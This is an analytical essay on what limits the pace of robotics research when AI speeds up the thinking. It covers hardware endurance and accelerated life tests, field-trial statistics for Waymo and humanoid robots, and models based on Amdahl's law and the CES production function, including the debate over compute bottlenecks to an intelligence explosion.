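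Heat can distort test results before any hardware breaks. In *AutoEval* (2025), the arm's motors overheated after eight hours and the test scores began to drift. The team therefore paused testing for 20 minutes every six hours, which takes up about 5% of the station's time. In *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026), a game-playing robot had noticeably more hardware errors after running continuously for about five and a half hours. Hardware caused 11 of its 20 recorded failures, and mistakes in perception or reasoning caused the other nine.

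Robot hands are especially exposed to damage, and most of their published endurance tests are short. Recent examples include the low-cost research hands *ORCA* (2025), *CRAFT* (2026), *Ruka-v2* (2026), *Aero Hand Open* (2026) and *PHD-Hand* (2026).

| Hand | Length of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CRAFT* | 1 hour of gripping and releasing an object | Joint error recorded, but not a lifetime |
| *ORCA* | 2.5 hours, 2,250 grasps | Nothing broke or overheated |
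| *Ruka-v2* | 5 hours | No motor exceeded its safe temperature |
| *Aero Hand Open* | Over 90 hours, more than 400,000 openings and closings | No cable failed |
| *PHD-Hand* | About 200 hours in total, at most two at a time | Fatigue study still to come |

ORCA's designers stopped their test after 2.5 hours because they considered that sufficient, and left tests to failure for later. A test in which nothing breaks gives only a lower limit on the mean time between failures. If the failure rate is constant, that limit is about a third of the test's length, at 95% confidence. The limit is therefore about 30 hours for Aero Hand Open, which ran for 90 hours, and about 50 minutes for ORCA.

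Commercial hands have higher ratings, but under conditions that are hard to compare. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) reports that a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, while makers rate leading hands for 300,000 to 500,000 cycles. Taken at face value, these ratings amount to one to two months of work. Companies that install robots also report that some popular hands fail after about 50 grasps of a five-kilogram object. Pei warns against calculating replacement intervals from such figures without matching loads and definitions of failure, but concludes that durability has become the main constraint on hand hardware.

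Makers of humanoid robots publish running hours more readily than breakdown counts. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an eleven-month deployment with more than 1,250 running hours and 90,000 metal parts loaded. It identifies the forearm as the most common point of hardware failure but reports only "minimal hardware failures" without a count, so outsiders cannot calculate the mean time between failures. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours fill 125 shifts, about what one robot would work in six months. This is consistent with what BMW told Fortune (2025), that a single robot was doing a single task, though Figure's chief executive had earlier spoken of a fleet.

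Figure's next model has a better public record, though on lighter work. heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* describes a demonstration in which three robots took turns sorting packages for 200 hours, with no hardware failure according to the company. By the T/3 rule, this supports a mean time between failures of at least 67 hours. A robot that broke down every 100 hours on average would still have a 14% chance of running for 200 hours without a failure.

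Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, which is enough for the company to calculate a much more precise failure rate. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, takes the hours and an assumed five-year lifespan from the company's stock-market filing, but gives no failure rate.

### From one hardware version to the next

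When the same part keeps failing, the team needs to revise the hardware. Tom's Hardware, citing DigiTimes, reported that Tesla's engineers asked for about two months to rework the Optimus humanoid because its joint motors overheated, its transmissions wore out too soon and its battery ran down too quickly.

A complete new robot takes longer. Oitzman (2026) reports in *Humanoid takes seven-month path to HMND 01 Alpha* that the London startup Humanoid went from concept to a working first prototype in seven months, compared with a traditional 18 to 24. Figure launched its second humanoid ten months after its first. Martin credits NVIDIA's simulation software with speeding up the work in *Figure Unveils Next-Gen Conversational Humanoid Robot With 3x AI Computing*, but that article appeared on NVIDIA's own blog. Neither account divides the months among design, fabrication, assembly and testing,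 so the gain from simulation remains unknown.

AI tools help most with design. Once a coding agent has drafted a part, a simulator can check whether it collides with other parts or whether a motor is too weak. After the BMW trial, Figure redesigned the wrist electronics, removing a circuit board and some moving cables so each motor controller could communicate directly with the main computer. An AI engineer might propose that change in minutes, but Figure learned that the forearm was the weak point by running robots in a factory for months.

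3D printing shortens fabrication, especially of the first versions. Fictiv, a manufacturing company, recommends printed parts for checking shape and fit, then machined metal and sheet metal for prototypes that have to survive stress tests. A lab with its own machine tools avoids a supplier's queue and delivery time, but it still has to wait for the machining. The whole structure of *Aero Hand Open* is printed, so a lab can make replacements for damaged structural parts itself, but it still has to order the seven motors, which account for about two thirds of the cost of materials.

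Mass production speeds up making later copies of a part more than making the first. Parts that took Figure more than a week to machine now take under 20 seconds with steel molds, according to *BotQ*, the company's description of its factory. But the molds require a large investment, and a new shape usually needs a new or altered mold. For its third humanoid, Figure redesigned nearly every component for these methods and spent a year building a network of suppliers.

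A small device can be quick to assemble. The LEAP Hand, a popular research hand, takes four hours, according to Pei. Figure went from building one humanoid robot a day to one an hour in less than 120 days, using more than 150 networked workstations. Just over 80% of the robots passed final inspection at the first attempt, and the rest needed further work.

These tools shorten testing less than any other step. Each new robot goes through more than 80 functional checks, then repeats squats, shoulder presses and jogging thousands of times. This "burn-in" exposes parts that were defective from the start. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* describes a separate program of 23 main safety tests for the battery, including repeated charging and temperature stress. Even after these tests, a larger fleet exposed failures that the company had never seen in a smaller one, and its engineers now use field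 failures to plan further revisions.

Researchers can also take a long time to start using new hardware. Abuelsamen found eight robot hands that researchers can buy or build but that none of the 113 papers surveyed used in experiments. Four other hands account for almost all the experiments. AI could do much of the work of switching to a new hand, such as writing control code and building a simulation model, so automated research might shorten this delay more than the time it takes to make the hand.

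### New sensors and artificial muscles

Some revisions need components that nobody can yet buy. Figure surveyed the touch sensors on the market, concluded that they wouldn't withstand everyday use, and developed its own. *And then we get the robots* describes the robot dexterity program of the British agency ARIA, which starts at an earlier stage, with the materials.

Three of its projects concern touch. One group is developing a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in a single skin. Another passes current through a continuous conducting skin and locates a touch from changes in voltage. The third detects touch through changes in magnetic fields.

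Other groups are looking for alternatives to electric motors, because motors small enough for a finger are much less useful and turn more of their power into heat. One design is a stack of layers with liquid droplets between electrodes, which squeezes together when current flows. Another uses a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle but needs a very high voltage, which the group is trying to reduce. One project saves on gearboxes by replacing the gears with magnets, and another uses clutches to share one gearbox among several joints.

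AI would help with some of these inventions more than others. A computer can accurately calculate the forces between magnets, so a good designer might need only a few prototypes of the magnetic gear. For the artificial muscle, researchers have to make a sample of each promising material, measure how far it contracts and flex it repeatedly to see whether it tears. AI can reduce the number of samples by choosing them well, but it needs measurements from earlier samples. A material that passes these tests still has to withstand use inside a hand.

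### Wear that takes time to appear

A fault that appears after 5,000 running hours takes about 208 days of nonstop running to find. A thousand robots can accumulate 5,000 robot-hours in five hours, but each will have run for only five hours. A large fleet is good for finding random failures, because their risk is the same in every robot-hour, but it can't make a bearing wear out sooner. The 96 phone-packaging robots each ran for less than eight hours, so their run could provide little evidence about wear.

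Breakdowns make tests take longer. At 68% availability, a robot needs about 308 days to reach 5,000 running hours. If it runs ten-hour shifts on weekdays, as in Figure's BMW trial, it needs 100 weeks. If engineers then replace the faulty part with a new design, the new part has to run for another 5,000 hours. Three 5,000-hour tests in a row take about 625 days even without interruptions.

Testing more copies of a robot somewhat shortens the wait for the first failure when lifetimes vary, because the weakest copy fails first. Reliability engineers often model lifetimes with the Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter is higher when failures cluster more tightly around a typical age. With a shape of 4, the first failure among 16 robots comes at about half the typical life of one robot. Halving the time again takes 256 robots. If all copies wear out at nearly the same age, extra robots save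 almost no time.

Accelerated life testing is meant to produce wear sooner than normal use would. The simplest method is to leave out the idle time. The Aero test opened and closed the hand 1.2 times a second, so it reached 400,000 cycles in under four days. A warehouse robot making 10,000 grasps a day would take 40 days to reach the same number. Engineers can also raise the load, vibration or temperature. At Figure's factory, the reliability team uses high-temperature ovens and machines that exercise individual actuators, according to The Robot Report.

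For damage caused by chemical reactions, such as the breakdown of insulation or grease, engineers often use the Arrhenius equation to estimate how much time heat saves:

speed-up = e^[(E / k) × (1 / T₁ − 1 / T₂)]

T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvins. E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction depends on temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. If a part normally runs at 40°C, the test heats it to 85°C, and E is 0.7 electronvolts, the damage proceeds 26 times as fast. Eight days in the oven then cause as much damage as 5,000 hours at 40°C.

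But the result depends heavily on E. If the true value is 0.5, the speed-up is only about 10 and the same eight days represent about 2,000 hours, so the team would approve a part that might fail at 3,000 hours. To measure E for a new material, researchers have to age samples at several temperatures, and the tests nearest normal conditions are the slowest.

Accelerated tests also miss some kinds of wear. The cables in many robot hands stretch under tension, and the amount depends on time as well as the number of grasps. A four-day test gives a cable only four days to stretch, however many times the hand closes. Dust, spilled liquids and knocks can also combine to damage a robot in ways that a test of one actuator doesn't reproduce. If a test applies too much heat or force, it can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, such as a softened plastic gear, and mislead engineers about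 what to fix.

The policy controlling a robot also affects its wear. In *AutoEval*, harsh contact with the surroundings caused many motor failures, and the system automatically repeated the affected trials. A life test with smooth, preprogrammed movements would underestimate the damage from a clumsy policy. If AI researchers change the policy every week, the robot's pattern of wear may change too.

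A lab that only wants to test policies can avoid part of the problem by replacing hands before they wear out. Materials for an Aero hand cost $314, or less than a tenth of a cent per cycle if the hand lasted 400,000 cycles. A company that wants to prove that its robot will last can't do this. Five years of ten-hour weekday shifts, for example, add up to 13,000 running hours, or about 18 months of nonstop testing.

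## Field trials and rare failures

Even a robot that passes every laboratory test needs field trials, which test it during ordinary use in places that nobody prepared for it. These trials take a long time because the worst failures are rare, and showing that a failure is rare takes many uneventful hours of operation. A large fleet can collect those hours quickly, as driverless cars have shown. But engineers still have to wait for winter to test the robots in winter conditions, and they have to make each fix before the fleet can test it.

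### What a laboratory leaves out

In a laboratory, researchers choose the objects, lighting and starting positions. Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.5* (2025) points out that every home has different objects in different places. People at home may also leave a bag on the stairs or reach for the same cup as the robot, and robots outdoors have to work in rain, glare and snow. A problem that arises once in a thousand tasks will probably not appear in a test of 50 tasks.

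Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, ran into such problems on California's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame in November 2026. Separately, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions, but the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo had driven on freeways for years before it offered freeway trips to passengers.

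### The rule of three

Suppose a robot completes n tasks without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because the robot may have been lucky. If each task is independent of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which so long a run of luck would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

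p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a household robot fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, the robot has to complete about 3,000 tasks in a row without failing, a result statisticians call the rule of three. At ten minutes a task, that is 500 hours, or about three weeks of nonstop work. In a home that gives the robot ten tasks a day, the test would take 300 days. With one robot in each of a hundred such homes, it would take three days.

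If the robot fails once during the trial, the requirement rises to about 4,740 tasks, or 790 hours, provided the team planned for that possibility in advance. A robot has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing the trial. One that fails on average once in 2,000 tasks, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

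Dangerous failures have to be much rarer than dropped towels. To show that a robot injures someone less than once in a million tasks, a company needs three million tasks without an injury. At ten minutes per task, that is 500,000 hours, which would take one robot 57 years or a thousand robots three weeks.

The arithmetic depends on the trials being independent. A robot that has folded 3,000 towels in one home may still walk into a glass door in another. For failures caused by something about the home, the sample size is the number of homes. If a robot works in thirty homes without such a failure, up to 10% of homes could still cause one. Someone also has to notice the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harms before trusting a count of zero. Robot trials need the same check,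 because a robot may chip plates while its owners are at work.

### How far a car must drive to prove itself

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher.

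Cars that sometimes crash need far more miles. Let λ₀ be the human death rate per mile and λ₁ the true rate of the driverless cars. The distance needed to show that λ₁ is lower is

miles = λ₁ × [(a + b) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The values a and b set the confidence and the power, as in the formula for comparing two policies. For 95% confidence that the cars are better, a is 1.645, and b is again 0.84. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths, showing that they are better takes 11.3 billion miles of driving. The table compares Kalra and Paddock's imagined fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, with Waymo's recent pace of around 200 million miles a year.

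| What the company wants to show | Miles needed | 100 cars | At 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 44 years |
| Death rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 57 years |
| Injury rate 20% below that of human drivers | 161 million | 7.3 years | 10 months |

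Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show self-driving cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them. They recommended adding simulations, accelerated tests and pilot studies.

Much safer cars need fewer test miles to show that they are safer than human drivers, but the formula stops working for them. For a car that causes 80% fewer deaths, it gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a car that causes no deaths needs 275 million. The formula relies on the normal distribution, and *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and two car industry studies for using that distribution when crashes are so few. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. Human drivers would average 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer would be good evidence of a lower rate, and the safer car would have an 87% chance of staying within that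 limit.

### What Waymo's miles have established

Google's cars, later Waymo's, drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. In February 2023, Waymo reported its first million miles with nobody in the driver's seat (Waymo, 2023). That total exceeded 220 million by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). In late October, Alphabet's chief executive put it above 300 million (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the current pace as 50 million miles a quarter.

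The project took about 14 years to reach its first million driverless miles and less than four more to drive the next 299 million. Most of the 14 years went into developing a car good enough to drive alone, and faster research might have shortened that part. After that, paying passengers helped fund the testing.

Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It compares them with police records of human driving in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, regardless of fault. The published figures imply that Waymo had about three of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The 95% estimate is uncertain because it rests on so few crashes, but the true reduction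 in serious crashes is probably at least 85%.

Human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars, which makes them an easier standard to beat. An insurance study covering 25 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. It probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but that threshold applies only to a record with no deaths. At 50 million miles a quarter, it would reach 580 million in early 2028.

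The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles to compare, so the freeway incidents are compatible with an excellent record on city streets. The five areas get little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance.

### What a larger fleet can and can't speed up

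Random failures appear sooner on the road with a larger fleet, just as in the laboratory, and the fleet operates in more kinds of places if the company spreads the vehicles out.

A larger test fleet doesn't shorten the wait for winter. Ten thousand cars driving in the northern hemisphere in July gather no data on icy roads. The company can send some to the southern hemisphere, but the streets and drivers there are different. If engineers change the software to fix a problem found in January, they may have to wait until the next winter to see whether the change works in ordinary traffic.

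Releasing a system in stages adds more waiting. Waymo typically starts in a new city with a specialist behind the wheel, then carries only its employees, and finally opens to the public. According to Waymo's blog, the company carried people from a waiting list in Dallas and Houston for about six months before opening the service to everyone in August 2026. Waymo may have spent some of that time adding cars rather than checking safety. A new vehicle model also starts with a specialist on board, even though the driving system has already covered hundreds of millions of miles in other cars.

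The slowest part may be learning whether a fix worked. Incidents similar to those in November had already led to restrictions on Waymo's freeway driving in May 2026. The company made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars were still entering construction zones in November. This cycle of failure, correction and renewed failure took six months. More cars on the freeway would probably have met a troublesome closure sooner, but they could not have tested the correction until it existed. Faster AI engineers would shorten the work on the correction, but regulators' reviews and the return to the road would still take time.

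### When the software changes

Strictly speaking, a safety record applies only to the version of the software that was tested. If engineers change the policy, the new version has no record of its own. This is especially a problem for automated research, which is supposed to produce new versions quickly.

If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles at the company's current pace. With no deaths over that distance, the rule of three would show only that the version's death rate was below 18 per 100 million miles, which is more than 16 times the human rate. But human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo about 11 at its present rate, so a month would be enough to confirm a large advantage in injury crashes. A company can therefore release new versions quickly and still measure common harms for each one, but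 not the rarest ones.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its mileage. Waymo acknowledges that it combines data from different software versions, because separating them would leave too little data on each version. It responds that safety researchers also combine data on different manufacturers' emergency brakes, and that recent miles dominate its total. Nearly a fifth of the miles came from April to June 2026 alone.

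Waymo also checks each version against fixed criteria before release. If approved versions keep doing well on the road, that is evidence for the approval process, and so for the next version it approves. This argument is reasonable for an update that resembles earlier ones but weaker for a completely new policy. The return of the construction-zone problem after May also shows that the process can let a known fault through.

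Three kinds of evidence can reduce the number of new miles a version needs:

- **Near-misses** are much more common than injuries. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a guideline for Indian hospitals, cites an old estimate by the safety researcher Heinrich of 300 near-misses and 29 minor injuries for each major one. If that ratio were fixed, counting near-misses would give a result about 300 times sooner. The guideline warns that people call it a law when it was only an estimate, and Waymo's own data show how such ratios can shift. Applying the human ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes would predict about ten serious crashes for Waymo, not three. An update could shift the ratio the other way, with fewer sudden stops but more severe crashes.
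- **Staged release** limits the harm while the evidence accumulates. If a tenth of Waymo's fleet ran a new version for a week, it would cover about 385,000 miles, in which human drivers would average one or two injury crashes. That is enough to reveal a disastrous update, but a slightly worse one would show up only in near-misses, if at all.
- **Scenario tests** put every version through the same difficult situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. Such tests can run again within hours of an update, but they contain only situations that somebody already knows about.

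### Humanoids in factories and homes

Humanoid robots have no field record comparable to Waymo's. Figure's 1,250-hour deployment at BMW, described earlier, is among the longest with published hours. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots took part. They loaded 90,000 parts in sets of three, or about 30,000 sets. If every set had been loaded correctly, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 10,000. But Figure gives only its targets of loading more than 99% of sets correctly and having no human interventions in a shift. The 99% target alone would allow almost 300 faulty loads. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that BMW also put up extra barriers and partitions. The trial was therefore a poor test of how the robots cope with people who appear unexpectedly.

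In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its new model, Helix 2.5. The robots put away toys, folded towels and made beds in rooms where no training data had been collected. A trial counted as a failure if the robot left one toy on the floor or a person intervened once for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A version without pretraining on recordings of human behavior succeeded in 9% of trials.

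Figure's home trials are good evidence that the pretraining helped, since Figure kept the other training conditions the same and the evaluation was blind. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because staff arranged the objects before each trial and the robots didn't spend months in a family's home. Figure will also need new homes to test a much-revised policy fairly, because the old ones are no longer unfamiliar once engineers have studied what went wrong there.

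Longer home trials are only starting. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported in June that 100 robots from the Chinese company GigaAI had entered household testing, but a day later China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) described the trial as a plan for the third quarter. At ten tasks a day each, the 100 robots would need more than eight years to complete the three million tasks that could rule out an injury rate of one in a million.

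A field trial overstates what a robot can do alone if it records tasks that needed remote help as successes. For example, 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot whose owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise difficult chores. A chore that needed the expert may satisfy the owner, but it counts as an intervention.

Household robots currently fail so often that researchers can find failures quickly. If each task takes ten minutes, a robot with Helix 2.5's success rate fails about every 23 minutes. At 99% success, the average wait for a failure is 17 hours of robot time, and at 99.9% it is 167 hours. Time in the field will therefore limit research much more than it does today as robots approach the reliability that households need.

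## How much faster research gets when only the thinking speeds up

If AI made all the thinking in robotics research instantaneous, building and testing would still limit its pace. With the step lengths assumed below, a hardware revision could go at most 1.33 times as fast as today, and a policy cycle at most 2.5 times as fast. The gain over many cycles could be much larger, because better thinking may also reduce the number of tests each advance needs. The size of that gain depends on how easily thinking can replace tests, which nobody has measured for robotics.

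### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described how the slow parts of a computation limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law to scientific research. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of less than 1/(1 − f), however large S is. For example, if 40% of the work becomes 90 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.65 times as fast.

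Here are two illustrations for robotics. The durations are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, and real projects vary widely.

| | Illustration 1: hardware revision | Illustration 2: policy cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking today | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| Other steps | 9 weeks of making, assembling and testing | 2 days of training and testing |
| Total today | 12 weeks | 5 days |
| Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | 1.29 | 2.17 |
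| Speed-up if thinking is instant | 1.33 | 2.5 |

In the hardware revision, a tenfold increase in thinking speed achieves 90% of the possible time saving, and making the thinking instant would save only another two days. The policy cycle has more room for improvement, partly because extra chips can shorten the training. If training takes one of the two days that remain when thinking is instant, and extra chips nearly eliminate it, the maximum speedup rises from 2.5x to 5x.

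Researchers can use faster thinking to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, cites Gustafson's law, which considers larger problems instead of shorter running times. A robotics team could compare a thousand fingertip designs on a computer before making one. The revision would still take at least nine weeks, but it might achieve more. The paper also cites Brooks's law, which says that communication overhead grows roughly with the square of a team's size. Ten researchers form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and a thousand form 499,500.

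Amdahl's law limits how much a cycle with fixed steps can speed up, but a project can also finish sooner by needing fewer cycles. Suppose a robot needs six hardware revisions at 12 weeks each, or 72 weeks in total. Instant thinking cuts that to 54 weeks. If better designs also halve the number of revisions, the project takes 27 weeks, which is 2.67 times as fast. If the first revision works, it takes nine weeks, which is eight times as fast.

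### When thinking can replace tests

Economists have a standard formula for production from two inputs that can partly replace each other. Applied to research, it is

Y = [α × E^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of research, L the amount of thinking and E the number of experiments researchers can run in a given time. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, describes how much experiments matter at today's mix of inputs. The exponent ρ describes how easily thinking can replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ) whatever the amounts of the two inputs, so economists call this the constant-elasticity formula.

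Now hold experiments at 1 and let thinking grow without bound. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, and the speed of research approaches

maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

With equal weights, α is 0.5. The maximum speedup is then 0.5^(−1), or 2, for an exponent of −1, and 0.5^(−5), or 32, for an exponent of −0.2. When the exponent is exactly 0, the formula becomes L^(1 − α) × E^α, which has no maximum. With equal weights, a hundred times as much thinking would then make research ten times as fast, and ten thousand times as much would make it a hundred times as fast.

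| Exponent ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No cap |

Jones (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that Amdahl's law is the special case in which ρ is −1. If α is the share of time that goes to physical work, the formula then reproduces both illustrations, giving 0.75^(−1) = 1.33 for the hardware revision and 0.4^(−1) = 2.5 for the policy cycle. With the same weights and ρ at −0.2, the caps become 4.2 and 98. Two people who agree on how long every step takes today could therefore still disagree by a factor of 39 about the cap on the policy cycle, if one assumes −1 and the other −0.2.

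The cap also rises in proportion to E, so a lab that can run and use twice as many experiments has twice the maximum speed, whatever the exponent. One way to raise E is to add robots and agents to run the experiments, although a larger fleet can't shorten a test that has to run for months.

### What the exponent might be

Jones reports that an earlier study estimated the exponent for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. This is the best evidence for a low cap, but the study measured how well team members' contributions combine, so its result may not apply to how thinking combines with experiments.

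Jones also suggests asking whether a field advanced much faster once one of its important tasks became vastly easier. A computer can run a regression in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly that much. AlphaFold greatly improved protein structure prediction, but drug development as a whole hasn't sped up by nearly as much. Both examples suggest that other steps soon become the limit. Jones expects AI to help most in fields such as pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking, and less in fields that depend heavily on experiments.

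A lab can raise this limit by shifting money to physical testing. Suppose testing takes half of a robotics lab's budget, AI makes everything else free and the exponent is −1. The lab can then spend its whole budget on tests and run twice as many, which raises the cap from 2 to 4. Jones's model includes this kind of reallocation, and its gains are still modest when AI does only a narrow range of tasks. If machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending and AI does half of their work, infinitely capable AI raises the rate of progress by only 44%.

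The only direct estimates for AI research lead to opposite conclusions. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how four AI companies divided their spending between researchers and computing power from 2014 to 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If a company responds by shifting its spending strongly toward computing, the two must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. This method gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies no cap on how much research can speed up when only the thinking gets faster.

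But it may be better to count experiments than computing power. Experiments at a realistic scale use more computing power as models grow, so a company can own far more chips and still run no more large experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of each company's largest models, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Neither estimate is reliable, because they had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that the companies always devoted the same fraction of computing power to research.

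A robotics study would face the same question, because a robot-hour doesn't always produce the same amount of evidence. The 770 trials needed to confirm an improvement from 50% to 60% success take about 14 station-hours at *RoboDojo*'s pace of 67 seconds each, but 128 station-hours for ten-minute household tasks. A lab that moved from the short tasks to the long ones and doubled its robot-hours could make fewer comparisons than before.

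Nobody has estimated the exponent for robotics, likely for several reasons. Whitfill and Wu could draw on public estimates of staff numbers, salaries, computing power and chip rental prices, but robotics companies publish few figures on robot time. A growing lab usually hires researchers and buys robots together, so their effects are hard to separate. Research groups also define success so differently that there is no agreed measure of progress. Finally, across the whole range of exponents in the table, a tenfold increase in thinking makes research between 1.8 and 3.2 times as fast. Differences that small would be hard to detect in a noisy study of today's labs, although the same exponents imply very different results for a thousandfold increase.

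*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to measure how easily thinking replaces experiments in AI companies. The best is to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power, but that is expensive. A company could save money by using AI agents as the extra labor. It could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. All three methods would work in robotics with station time in place of computing power. For instance, a lab could give some projects ten times as many AI agents as others but the same access to robots.

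### The parallel dispute over computing power

In AI research, this argument is about whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Skeptics say researchers learn what works by running experiments, which use computing power. In a post, the research group Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7 from US manufacturing, which corresponds to an exponent of about −0.4. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that with that exponent, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today. Other economic estimates of the exponent run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives caps from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

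Davidson considers these estimates weak evidence about AI research. They usually come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also tend to cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has nowhere to put them, but it can reorganize over the years, and long-run estimates are closer to zero. Most of the studies also measure the effect of having more workers rather than smarter ones. Eight AI researchers answered a survey, and their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best.

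Davidson's most important argument for AI is that when an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Researchers may also learn from smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early or find improvements that need no large experiments. Davidson concludes that the exponent for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of computing power might have little effect at first and a large one later. On that basis, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI software could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year without more hardware.

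One reader objected that the formula fits history badly. It treats the two inputs alike, so with a low exponent, extra computing power without extra thinking would soon be useless too. Yet computing power for AI experiments has grown about a hundred million times in 13 years, far more than research labor, and companies still want more. Davidson found this a compelling argument against low exponents. The argument is weaker if what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, because that number hasn't grown in the same way and may have fallen.

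The same reader imagined an AI company staffed by aliens who think ten times as slowly as people and are no better than the median employee. The company would presumably progress much more slowly, perhaps by a factor of ten. If so, it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of faster and better thinking ended exactly at the human level. Davidson calls this probably the strongest argument against the idea that large experiments cap the pace of progress, but says a skeptic could still answer that extra computing power would be useless to the aliens. Researchers in real companies do want more computing power, which suggests that experiments already hold them back.

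Another reader doubted that software research would give AI good judgment in other sciences. An AI can practice writing fast code on a computer, but to learn which chemistry experiments are worth running, it needs experience with chemistry experiments. Davidson replied that AI systems could share what they learn. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert may see ten of them, while an AI could learn from all 1,000. Sharing would help robotics too, but somebody would still have to run the experiments.

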